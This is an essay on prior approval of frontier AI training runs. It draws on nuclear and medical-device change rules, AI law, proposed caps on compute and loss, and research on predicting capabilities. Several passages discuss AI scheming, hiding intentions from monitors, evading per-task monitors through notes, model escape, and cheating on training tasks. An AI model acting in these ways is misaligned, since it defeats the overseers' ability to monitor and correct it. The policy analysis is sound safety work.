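| RL compute | Partly, if the developer's records separate it from other work | Yes, because RL teaches the model to act |
| Classes of data | Partly, by sampling the data and inspecting the filters | Yes, for subjects such as virology |
| Training methods | With difficulty, by reading code and questioning staff | Yes, because a new method can raise ability without more compute |
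| Tools given to the model | Yes, by inspecting the training environment | Yes, because tools let a model affect other systems |
| Use of AI in the work | Partly, from logs of what the AI systems did | Indirectly, because they may introduce changes that no person has read |
| Tests and their dates | Yes, by attending them | Indirectly, because they limit how long a surprise goes unnoticed |

Compute is the easiest of these to check from outside. Belfield suggests that auditors of the largest data centres could receive anonymised usage reports. In one scheme he describes, the auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

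That protects trade secrets, but it also keeps the auditor from telling pretraining apart from RL. Much of the compute in RL goes to running the model on tasks, which from outside looks like serving customers. To hold the developer to separate figures for the two, a reviewer would need its internal records and some way to confirm that they are complete.

Training methods are the hardest part of the plan to specify. Two engineers can use the same name for different procedures, and a small change to how a developer scores the model's attempts can matter more than a large change to the batch size. An inspector who can read the code would help, but a plan that described every line would quickly go out of date.

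### What a reactor operator may change without asking

Every US power reactor has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and how it would withstand a list of accidents. Section 50.59 of the NRC's rules lets an operator change the plant or its procedures, or run tests the report does not describe, without a licence amendment only if the licence's technical specifications stay the same and none of eight criteria applies. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* gives the current text. The left column below groups the eight criteria, and the right column suggests what each group might become for a training run.

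| A reactor operator must ask if the change would... | A possible counterpart for a training run |
|---|---|
| make an accident, or a malfunction of important safety equipment, more than minimally more likely (two criteria) | make it more likely that the model escapes or that someone steals the weights |
| make the consequences of either more than minimally worse (two criteria) | raise the forecast of a dangerous ability |
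| make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result (two criteria) | give the model a way to cause harm that the safety case did not consider |
| exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | loosen a limit on the cluster, such as the ban on internet access |
| depart from the method of analysis behind the safety report | replace the agreed way of forecasting or testing the model |

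The operator applies the criteria itself, but it must write down why the change needs no amendment, keep the record and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. A company building under a combined licence must report at least every six months until the NRC makes its final finding.

The NRC added the word "minimal" to the rule in 1999. Before then, an operator needed approval for any change that involved an "unreviewed safety question", as the NRC explained in the Federal Register (1998). Under that wording, even a tiny possible increase in the probability of an accident could count. The NRC decided that operators should not have to ask about increases too small to matter, which left operators to judge which increases were that small.

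In 1997, NRC staff also concluded that an operator has to analyse a plant before and after a change using the same valid method. AI reviewers would soon face the same issue. Suppose a developer adds training compute and also adopts a new forecasting formula. The old formula predicted 17-hour tasks for the original plan, and the new one predicts 12-hour tasks for the revised plan. This comparison doesn't show the effect of the added compute, because the developer hasn't run the new formula on the original plan.

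The rule treats the safety report as already including earlier changes of this kind, so each new change is compared with the plant as it now stands, and small increases can add up. Five changes that each lengthened the forecast by 12 per cent, an increase a developer might call minimal, would take it from 17 hours to about 30. An AI regulator would do better to measure every change against the plan it originally approved.

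The NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would also let an operator show that an increase is minimal by calculating the change in the expected frequency of core damage or of a large early release of radioactivity. The NRC would need to have accepted the operator's risk model in an earlier application, and the plant would have to keep its safety margins and layers of defence. Nobody has a comparably accepted model of AI catastrophes, so for now a numerical trigger for a training run has to use something cruder, such as compute.

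### Changes during construction

The NRC controls a certified design under Part 52 more tightly, and it sorts the design information into tiers. Tier 1 is the certified core of the design, including the acceptance tests, and a company needs an exemption to depart from it. Tier 2 is the supporting detail, which a company may change under criteria much like those in section 50.59. Between them is Tier 2*, which the NRC created for details it wanted to control but not certify, and changing those takes a licence amendment. According to FindLaw, the company also keeps its own copy of the design document and adds each departure to it, so the description of the plant stays current. A developer could keep its declared training plan current in the same way.

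Southern Nuclear needed nearly 200 licence amendments while building Vogtle. The AP1000 certification put far more into Tier 2* than the NRC would choose today. It included one entire document, so the company needed an amendment even to edit that document's bibliography. In 2018 the NRC let Southern Nuclear apply the Tier 2 process to Tier 2* items, with nine extra criteria for deciding when to ask for approval. The two most recently certified designs have no Tier 2*.

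The July proposal would go further. Tier 2* information for the AP1000 would become ordinary Tier 2, and companies could alter Tier 1 design descriptions without approval unless a change met one of the criteria. Any change to an acceptance test would still need an amendment. That seems a sensible limit, because the rest of the licence would do little to constrain a developer that could change its own pass marks without approval.

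The tiers also let companies make some significant changes without approval. The Tier 2 criteria for severe accidents covered only "ex-vessel" ones, in which molten fuel escapes the reactor vessel. In 2012 NRC staff pointed out that, in the worst case, a company could permanently disable equipment meant for other severe accidents without asking anyone. The July proposal would close this gap, 14 years after the staff raised it. Whoever writes the list of material changes for AI will probably leave something out too, and a correction that took 14 years would come too late for the training run.

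Part 53, the newer set of rules, deals with delay more leniently. A company that holds a combined licence but has not yet received its final finding can start building a change that needs an amendment, then request the amendment within 45 days. If the NRC refuses, the company has to undo the work at its own expense. An AI developer could undo a change more easily, by deleting the new weights and going back to a checkpoint saved before the change. But a model in training, unlike an unfuelled reactor, could do harm during those 45 days.

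The licence restricts the regulator too. The NRC can impose new requirements on a certified design only on grounds listed in its rules, and the July proposal would remove one of the seven grounds, making plants more alike. Developers would want similar protection against a reviewer who changes their mind halfway through a training run. Their claim to it would be fair if the reviewer had merely reconsidered, but much weaker if a checkpoint had turned out more capable than forecast.

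### Medical software with its changes approved in advance

Some medical device developers want to keep improving their products after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves them. A company that sells software for reading scans, for example, may want to retrain it on images from a new machine. It would normally have to submit a new application if the change was significant.

A company can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application to the FDA, describing future changes to its device. Once the FDA has authorised the device and the plan together, the company can make those changes without applying again. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists three parts: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects.

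The current version is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to the National Law Review, the agency issued it on 18 August, after a first version in December 2024. It covers all three of the main routes by which devices reach the US market. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also sets out when a modification still requires a new submission, with a flowchart and worked scenarios. Broadly, a company has to apply again if it goes beyond the changes it listed or does not follow the method it promised. Knobbe Martens, a law firm, quotes the FDA's reminder that its guidance is not legally enforceable, though Congress wrote the plans themselves into law in 2022.

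The FDA had already authorised an example, Caption Guidance, in February 2020, along with the manufacturer's plan for later modifications. The software instructs a nurse or doctor taking ultrasound images of the heart on how to move the probe until the picture is good enough for diagnosis.

An AI regulator could borrow the idea of approving a change together with its test. But Caption Guidance has one task, so its maker can show that a new version performs at least as well as the old one. A frontier model has no single task, and the reviewer worries that a change will make it *better* at something. A training plan would therefore need upper limits on particular abilities, whereas a medical plan mainly needs minimum levels of performance.

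The FDA also has a working device to examine when it approves the plan. A reviewer of an AI model has a base model to examine only after pretraining, when the developer wants permission for successive rounds of RL. The FDA's method would probably fit that stage better than it would fit the whole training run.

### What AI law requires now

No AI law in the European Union or the United States makes a developer wait for approval of a training plan. Existing laws mostly require developers to give notice or publish documents.

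Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes such a risk once a model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that has set aside the chips knows the figure in advance, so the Commission may hear about a model that does not exist yet. The developer does not have to wait for a reply. Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, argues that internal research models and testing before a product reaches the market generally fall outside the Act, so the Act might not cover an accident in a sealed test environment.

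The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. The Commission calls this threshold indicative. When a developer continues to train its own model, the guidelines count the result as the same model, so the threshold would not apply to a change of plan halfway through a run.

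California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any later fine-tuning and RL. The largest of them must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Every covered developer must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI records why it accepts a model's remaining risks and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate those reasons. A developer could attach a similar list to a training plan, and the reviewer could add to it.

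In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report planned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Belfield, writing while the order was in force, said companies had to notify the government before a frontier run, describe the security around it, report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and share the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

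Belfield's route to prior approval would extend these duties one at a time. The developer would first have to give notice of a run. As models grow more dangerous, it would also have to file a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, with evidence of the abilities and risks it expects, details of its information security and its plans for testing. Independent assessors could comment on the filing or carry out the assessment themselves. In the last step, the developer could not begin the run until the regulator was satisfied that the risks were low enough. A government could enforce these requirements by letting only companies that take part accumulate large numbers of advanced chips, and by halting runs that break the rules. The scheme would still need a rule for plans that change after approval.

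Anthropic's draft bill does not include that last step. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, it would require tests and outside evaluators, and let the government block the *release* of a model that imminently threatened to kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Amodei's proposal, which would let regulators block training as well, is closer to Belfield's.

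### A change in the middle of a run

Suppose the invented developer, whose forecast is 17 hours (34 with its twofold margin) against a threshold of 40, declared 4×10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining and 1×10²⁶ of RL. Halfway through, it decides to double the RL compute and add a new training method in which the model keeps notes between tasks and learns to use them.

The reviewer could set a numeric trigger by asking how much extra compute the margin can absorb. Task length doubles with each threefold rise in effective compute, so a rise of 28 per cent would bring the forecast, with its margin, to the threshold:

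34 hours × 2^(ln 1.28 / ln 3) ≈ 40 hours

The reviewer rounds down and requires new approval if total compute exceeds the plan by more than 25 per cent. The developer's new total is 6×10²⁶ FLOP, which is 20 per cent over, so it does not need new approval. The forecast rises to 19 hours, or 38 with the margin. A test like the Commission's would not require new approval either, because the extra training uses a fifth of the original compute and the threshold is a third.

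The result depends heavily on whether the reviewer measures the increase against RL compute or total compute. A trigger based on RL compute alone would fire easily, since RL compute has doubled. If the developer had split its compute equally between the two stages, the same doubling would have raised the total by 50 per cent and triggered every version of the rule. The calculation also assumes that a FLOP of RL adds as much ability as a FLOP of pretraining, which is doubtful.

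The new method uses no extra compute, so it would not set off a trigger based on compute. Yet the doubled RL has already used up most of the margin, and a 7 per cent gain in training efficiency would use up the rest. With a 50 per cent gain, the forecast would be 25 hours, or 50 with the margin, and the argument for approval would fail. Belfield says that his compute-based proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly.

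A judgement-based trigger modelled on section 50.59 gives a different answer. Whether going from 17 hours to 19 is "more than minimal" is debatable, but the method clearly meets two of the criteria. First, monitors that read one task at a time might miss a plan that the model carries from task to task in its notes, a way of causing harm that the original safety case did not consider. Second, the developer's proxy runs were trained without the method, so its forecast no longer describes the model it is making. The developer would therefore have to ask permission even if it had no idea how much the method would help.

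| Change | Numeric trigger (25 per cent of total compute) | Judgement-based trigger |
|---|---|---|
| RL compute doubled | Does not fire | Arguable |
| New method added | Does not fire | Fires |
| Both | Does not fire | Fires |
| Hardware fails and the developer repeats 30 per cent of the run | Fires | Does not fire |

The last row shows a false alarm. The repeated work adds nothing to the model, but chip records would show the extra use.

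The judgement-based trigger does better in this example because the person applying it is honest and notices the problem with the notes. In practice that person would be an employee of the developer, under pressure to keep an expensive run going. A numerical trigger is appealing partly because an auditor and the developer should reach the same answer. A regulator could use both triggers and require a fresh application if either fired, with a quick exemption for repeated work. It would also need to see the developer's reasons sooner than the NRC does. A summary every six months could arrive after the run had finished, so the developer might file its written evaluation before making the change and give the reviewer a few days to object.

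### Plans that change every day

Researchers adjust a large run constantly, because tasks turn out to be too easy or the model finds a way to cheat. Suppose a 90-day run involves one such adjustment a day, one in ten needs approval, and each approval pauses the run for a week. The nine approvals would add 63 days. Southern Nuclear's nearly 200 amendments were spread over about eleven years, or fewer than 20 a year, and the NRC still concluded that many had not been worth the effort.

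Delay could also make a run less safe if a developer put off fixing a fault because the fix needed approval. The rule should let a developer stop the run, cut compute or add monitoring at any time without approval. The case for exempting other safety measures is less clear. For example, a reviewer would want to know about any plan to penalise suspicious reasoning, because this can teach a model to hide its intentions.

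Belfield argues that the burden would be small, because only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, each does so once or twice a year, and they already plan the runs carefully. This is a good answer to worries about the burden on the industry as a whole, and small experiments would be exempt. It is less convincing for a company in the middle of a run, because even a careful plan may stop being the best one within the first week.

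The developer can declare ranges in its training plan. It might ask to use between 1×10²⁶ and 2×10²⁶ FLOP of RL, tasks from named classes, and any of several methods it has already tried in proxy runs. The doubling in the example would then have been within the plan. The reviewer would judge the safety case at the most dangerous point in the range, where the forecast is 38 hours including the margin, and approve it.

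New methods are harder to cover, because a developer cannot list a method it has not thought of. It could instead declare a procedure for deciding whether to use one, as medical companies do. The developer would train two small models, one with the method and one without, and go ahead only if the gain was below an agreed limit. The limit would have to be low, since some gains grow with scale, as Chinchilla's did. The procedure would also need a check on behaviour, because a method can make a model harder to monitor without making it more capable.

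A developer can declare very wide ranges, but this makes the plan harder to approve. If the invented developer asked for up to 3×10²⁶ FLOP of RL, the forecast at the top of the range would be 42 hours with the margin, and the reviewer would have to refuse. To keep that much freedom, the developer would have to accept a tighter limit elsewhere, for instance by declaring less pretraining.

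## Objections to any approval before training

A developer can narrow its plan until a reviewer accepts it, but some critics think reviewers should not be weighing such plans at all. One group thinks nobody can yet make a good enough argument that training very capable models is safe, so governments should refuse such runs or set a cap for everyone. The other thinks training should not need permission and regulators should wait until there is a model to test.

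### A halt above a fixed size

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans at every cognitive task) to be extremely dangerous. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They start from a common expert estimate that AI has roughly a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction, and argue that no other industry is allowed to run such a risk.

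| Training compute | What the agreement would do |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban the run |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Require approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Leave the developer alone |

Training GPT-4 took about 20 times the upper limit, and the invented developer plans to use 5×10²⁶ FLOP, which is 500 times the limit. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

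Governments would enforce the limits by finding existing AI chips and tracking new ones. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The agreement would also ban research that makes general AI models more capable, because a cap on compute alone would allow stronger models every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years after the agreement would match one of 2.7×10²⁵ FLOP at the start. They also cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, so a single invention can equal roughly two years of progress.

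Scher and colleagues prefer limits on training to case-by-case review because they think a reviewer would have no reliable basis for a decision. They argue that the field cannot predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities, and that nobody, regulators included, knows how to align a very advanced AI with human values. They also want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because once one exists, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how companies train new ones, which would take more invasive measures.

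They accept approvals in the middle band, but only for runs that are well below the size of current frontier models and use methods inspectors recognise. The halt might last decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include an alignment field that has been solving problems for years, broad agreement that its methods work, and a single project under global monitoring. The details are undecided and, by the plan's own account, the political will does not exist yet.

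### How much evidence would be enough

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt is almost as pessimistic about the evidence, but he draws a different conclusion. If a company builds AI within four years that can outperform top human experts and replace nearly everyone who does cognitive work, he puts the chance that it also makes a "high-assurance" safety case at under 20 per cent. Such a case might show, for instance, that the company, over its whole lifetime, adds less than 0.25 per cent to the risk of an existential catastrophe.

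One obstacle is security, because the company would probably have to protect its weights against the highest-priority operations of the most capable governments, the top of RAND's five security levels. Greenblatt thinks no company is likely to manage that in four years.

The other obstacle is scheming, where a model pretends to share its developers' aims while working against them. If the evidence from tests and research were all favourable, which he considers about 15 per cent likely, he would still put the chance of scheming at around 3 per cent. That chance would have to fall a further twelvefold to reach 0.25 per cent, and the company would have to achieve most of that through restrictions on the model. He sees perhaps a 40 per cent chance that even a tenfold reduction would be a greater burden than a company could bear.

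His estimates are for models that already exist. A developer with only a plan has less evidence, so the odds before training are presumably worse. He also points out that a model may well be safe even if nobody can prove it, so a regulator applying his standard would refuse some safe models along with the dangerous ones.

Greenblatt doesn't conclude that companies should stop. He expects none to stop alone, and thinks a company more careful than its rivals probably shouldn't, because it could use its stronger models to reduce the danger from the others. A halt imposed on every company would largely remove that reason, but he doubts governments will act in time. When he wrote, few AI companies had said publicly that slowing down might ever be right. OpenAI has since halted work for 11 days and Anthropic has delayed a training run for at least six weeks, but he had in mind a pause of many years.

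A regulator could reply that 0.25 per cent is too strict. Greenblatt agrees that a case for 5 per cent would be easier to make, but he thinks it would probably need the same level of security. Companies could also use earlier AI systems for safety research. On optimistic assumptions, he estimates that this would add about six years of progress, five of them from systems that need safety cases of their own.

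### OpenAI's proposed limits

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower gains in capability so that safety work could keep up. OpenAI made a more specific proposal in November with Jakub Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which argues for perplexity as a measure that all developers could share. Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until people can understand and monitor AI much better. His example of sufficient progress is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

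Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, reproduces the central paragraph, in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what they will be, and says developers may not be testing for them today. MIRI wants a cap for a similar reason.

Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a post with a broader version. They want limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The first threshold would depend on how well people can monitor a model.

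Both proposals set a limit and a condition for going beyond it. Below the limit, a developer would not need permission. At the limit, Pachocki's version would make every developer wait for an advance in monitoring, however good its own plan. Altman and Brockman ask for a demonstration that sufficient safeguards are in place, which a single developer could perhaps provide for itself. That would bring their scheme closer to a safety case.

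Neither proposal includes a number. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki gave no level for the first limit and no starting date. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman also don't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Pachocki had been more definite in September, when he wanted commitments like OpenAI's own framework to become widely mandatory and be enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

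The exit condition is also vague. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, writes that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is, and that nobody is likely to find a way soon. MIRI's agreement has this problem too, because if no safety case can justify a run, it isn't obvious what could justify lifting the cap.

### What a cap has to assume

A cap spares the reviewer from forecasting each model, but whoever sets it still has to make one forecast for all models. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, so they chose a low limit. It is just below the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4×10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5×10²⁴ FLOP), both of which anyone can download. In effect, the limit rests on a comparison with models already in use, and this seems a fairly strong form of that argument because the models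 are so widely available.

The comparison holds only while methods stay the same, so the plan depends heavily on the research ban. A compute cap also assumes that ability comes mainly from training. Scher and colleagues concede that the cap would be weaker if models improved by using more compute when answering questions.

A cap on loss partly solves this problem, because a better pretraining method lowers the loss however much compute the run uses. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers a loss cap to a limit on compute alone for this reason. But whoever sets the cap has to know how much danger each further drop in loss brings. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki concedes that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, and that small improvements near that minimum will bring larger gains in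 ability.

Suppose a developer's best model has a loss of 0.80 and the cap is 0.70. If the floor is 0.50, the developer has to remove a third of the loss above the floor. By the rule from Hoffmann's constants, in which that part of the loss falls as compute to the power −0.154, this takes about 14 times as much compute:

(0.30 / 0.20)^(1/0.154) ≈ 14

If the floor is 0.60, the developer has to remove half, which takes about 90 times as much training. A regulator that did not know the floor could not tell how much more training its cap allowed, let alone what a model at 0.70 could do.

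Developers can also improve a model without changing its loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal loss, scores on Epoch's capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. He concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, with an uncertainty range of about a third to three-quarters of the present speed.

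Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to the leading companies' private models. The result might be optimistic, because under a cap those companies would presumably put far more effort into post-training. OpenAI's own loss figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, according to Don't Worry About the Vase, although GPT-5.2 was much more capable.

A loss cap is also open to manipulation. Stein-Perlman thinks a developer could easily raise a model's loss on purpose while barely reducing the abilities that matter. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be easier to game.

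Measuring loss per token causes less trouble than it seems to, because researchers can correct for differences in how models split words into tokens, as Ivanov did. Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token and makes them look closer to any limit. Microsoft's AI chief says the companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Differences in the test data would remain after the correction.

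Stein-Perlman's more serious complaint is that researchers would keep finding better methods while the cap was in place. A developer could use them all at once when the cap rose, and a rival that stole them could ignore the cap. He would rather limit compute, or require a delay before companies use new models.

Defenders of a cap can reply that it doesn't have to be accurate if it is low enough. Every developer faces the same limit, and a company cannot wear a regulator down by submitting a slightly better forecast each time. But Scher and colleagues accept that their low cap would give up useful AI, end the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also have to cover almost everyone. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

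### Why training might need no licence

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues against an FDA-style licensing body in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He wrote the piece after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model the company considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability.

Ball's first objection is that a general-purpose technology brings so many kinds of risk that he struggles to imagine one agency handling them all. A drug regulator, by contrast, knows which disease a drug is for. He also expects political pressure from both the AI industry and groups that oppose AI, either of which could capture the agency. And he thinks a licensing body would concentrate too much power over a technology that will be used throughout the economy.

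Recent American politics makes the worry about pressure more concrete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterm elections, while President Trump still opposes broad restrictions. A new agency would therefore work for both sides at once.

Ball's objections apply to licensing in general. The case against licensing training is stronger, because a reviewer can judge harm much better once there is a model to test. Suppose 100 developers file plans, 5 of which would lead to dangerous models. The reviewer correctly flags 4 of those 5, but also flags 20% of the harmless plans. The reviewer would then refuse 23 runs, 19 of them harmless, and approve one dangerous run. Nobody would learn which refusals were mistakes, because the refused models would never be trained.

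Refusing to approve a training run might prevent benefits as well as harms. Anthropic held Mythos back and shared it with companies including JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft so that they could repair weaknesses in important software. A regulator that had blocked the training run would have prevented those repairs.

Ball supports oversight that doesn't require companies to get permission before training. He wants national transparency rules for the most serious risks and government testing of frontier models, and he wants private organisations such as METR to inspect companies and check their safety claims.

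The worry about breadth has a fairly good answer, because an agency that approves training runs could consider a short list of catastrophic harms instead of every use of AI. Ball's own list of the most serious categories begins with cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous systems. Capture is harder to answer, though it can affect any overseer, including private inspectors who depend on a company's cooperation. On concentration of power, Scher and colleagues reply that without public oversight, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence.

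Waiting for tests also assumes that nothing goes wrong before or during them, despite the risk of theft and the break-ins of 2026. Ball himself calls Mythos roughly "on trend" for its size and computing power. If so, a reviewer might have predicted its hacking ability and required better security before the run, although trends are easier to recognise afterwards. The objection from testing is therefore strongest against refusing a run because of a forecast. It is much weaker against requiring a secure cluster and a schedule of tests, since the 19 harmless developers would have spent some money but could still have trained their models.

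### Four questions behind the disagreement

Supporters of case-by-case approval, of caps and of waiting for tests give different answers to four questions:

1. **Predictability.** Can anyone tell from compute or loss which dangerous abilities a model will have? A reviewer needs this to judge a single plan, and a government needs a rougher version of it to choose a cap.
2. **Change of method.** Does a forecast survive when developers train in a new way? If it doesn't, proxy runs mislead the reviewer and a fixed compute limit slowly stops meaning what it did.
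3. **Gains after training.** How much more can a model do once people have added further training, tools and better prompts? Large gains would weaken a loss cap and any approval that relied on a small elicitation margin.
4. **The record of forecasts.** How close have past predictions of AI capability come, and did they tend to be too low? A poor record would support both MIRI and those who want to wait for tests.

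## Whether dangerous abilities can be predicted from scale

Developers can predict a planned model's loss much better than they can predict what it will be able to do. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most 1/10,000 of its compute, but to forecast its programming ability, OpenAI needed larger models than these and left out the hardest problems. A reviewer who is worried that a model could help someone attack a power grid needs a forecast of its abilities.

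Dangerous abilities are hard to predict from loss partly because loss is an average over every token in the test data, and most tokens are ordinary. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measured models separately on 546 domains of English text and code, because a good average can hide a poor fit to a particular subject. It found that the most common strings dominate the loss. Suppose that one token in 100,000 concerns some dangerous technique, and that scaling up a model cuts its loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. The probability it gives the right token rises from under 1 per cent to about 37 per cent, but this lowers its average loss by only 0.00004, too little to notice on a chart.

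### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected results from five model families, including GPT-3 and PaLM. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, and argued that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters solved almost none of a set of short arithmetic problems, but scores rose sharply from that size on.

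A more worrying example is Word in Context, a test in which a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected this was because the model reads text in only one direction. PaLM, which also reads in one direction but has 540 billion parameters, later scored well above chance. A reviewer in 2020 might easily have accepted the developers' explanation as an inability argument.

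Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. They tested this in three ways:

- They scored GPT-3 models on arithmetic again, giving partial credit for answers that were nearly right. The jump became a smooth rise. With more test questions, they also found that the small models had been doing slightly better than chance all along.
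- They examined the abilities that others had called emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. More than 92 per cent appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which give no partial credit. When they rescored one model family with a rule that rewards probability placed on the right answer, the jumps disappeared.
- They produced apparent jumps on purpose in image-processing networks by choosing a suitably harsh scoring rule.

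Wei and colleagues had themselves found that, on six tasks, loss on the correct answers was already improving at sizes where the models' scores were still at chance.

Suppose, for example, that a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and that its chance of success is the same at each step and doesn't depend on the other steps. If that chance is 80 per cent, the model finishes the task 0.8¹⁰ of the time, or about 11 per cent.

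| Success at each step | Completes all 10 steps | Completes all 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | Almost never |
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 97% | 74% | 22% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

A model's steady progress on individual steps looks like a sudden jump from almost constant failure to success when only completed 50-step tasks are counted.

### Why smooth progress may not reassure a reviewer

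The obvious reply is that completed tasks are what matter. Wei made this point about arithmetic in a 2023 blog post, arguing that a person who asks for a sum wants the exact answer. It applies even more to dangerous abilities. An exploit with nine of its ten steps right does not break into the system, and a pathogen recipe with one wrong step may produce nothing. If the harm is all-or-nothing, an all-or-nothing score measures it correctly and the jump is real.

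This reply seems right about AI agents working alone but only partly right about people who use AI. A skilled attacker can do the steps a model fails, so a model that manages seven steps in ten already saves that attacker a lot of work. A model's usefulness to experts therefore probably rises more smoothly with scale than its ability to act without them.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. If a smooth quantity underlies a jump in ability, a forecaster who knows what to measure can extrapolate it to predict when the jump will come. But the forecaster has to know the task's steps in advance, and Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo chose their smoother measures after seeing the results. The calculation also fails if one step is impossible for every small model, because the product of the steps' success rates is zero until that step becomes possible.

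Multiplying the success rates of each step magnifies forecasting errors. Suppose a developer forecasts 90 per cent success at each step and could be wrong by 3 percentage points either way. The chance of completing a ten-step attack is then anywhere from 25 to 48 per cent. For a 50-step attack, it ranges from about 0.1 to 2.7 per cent, a factor of nearly 30. An attacker who can try a hundred times would usually fail at the lower rate and usually succeed at the higher one.

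Sometimes researchers can find a quantity inside the model that grows smoothly even though the ability appears abruptly. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a very small network to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. The network memorised its examples and did badly on new ones for a long time, then abruptly got them right. By examining its weights, they found that the general procedure it used to solve new examples had been forming gradually well before its test scores improved. Nobody has traced hacking ability this way in a frontier model, and the researchers had to understand the small network's solution before they could trace its growth.

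### Forecasting from smaller models

Schaeffer returned to the subject with a larger group in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), which looks at multiple-choice tests. They found that compute is strongly linked to the probability a model gives to the correct answer, but the link gets weaker with each step from that probability to the final score.

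The reason is that a model has to give the correct answer a higher probability than particular wrong ones. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2 per cent and each wrong answer 1 per cent. A larger model gives the correct answer 10 per cent but one of the wrong answers 12 per cent, so it gets the question wrong. A forecaster would therefore also have to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers change with scale, which the group suggests might be possible.

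Dangerous tasks are rarely multiple-choice, so this problem does not carry over directly, but a similar one probably arises because at each step an agent chooses between an action that works and others that only look reasonable.

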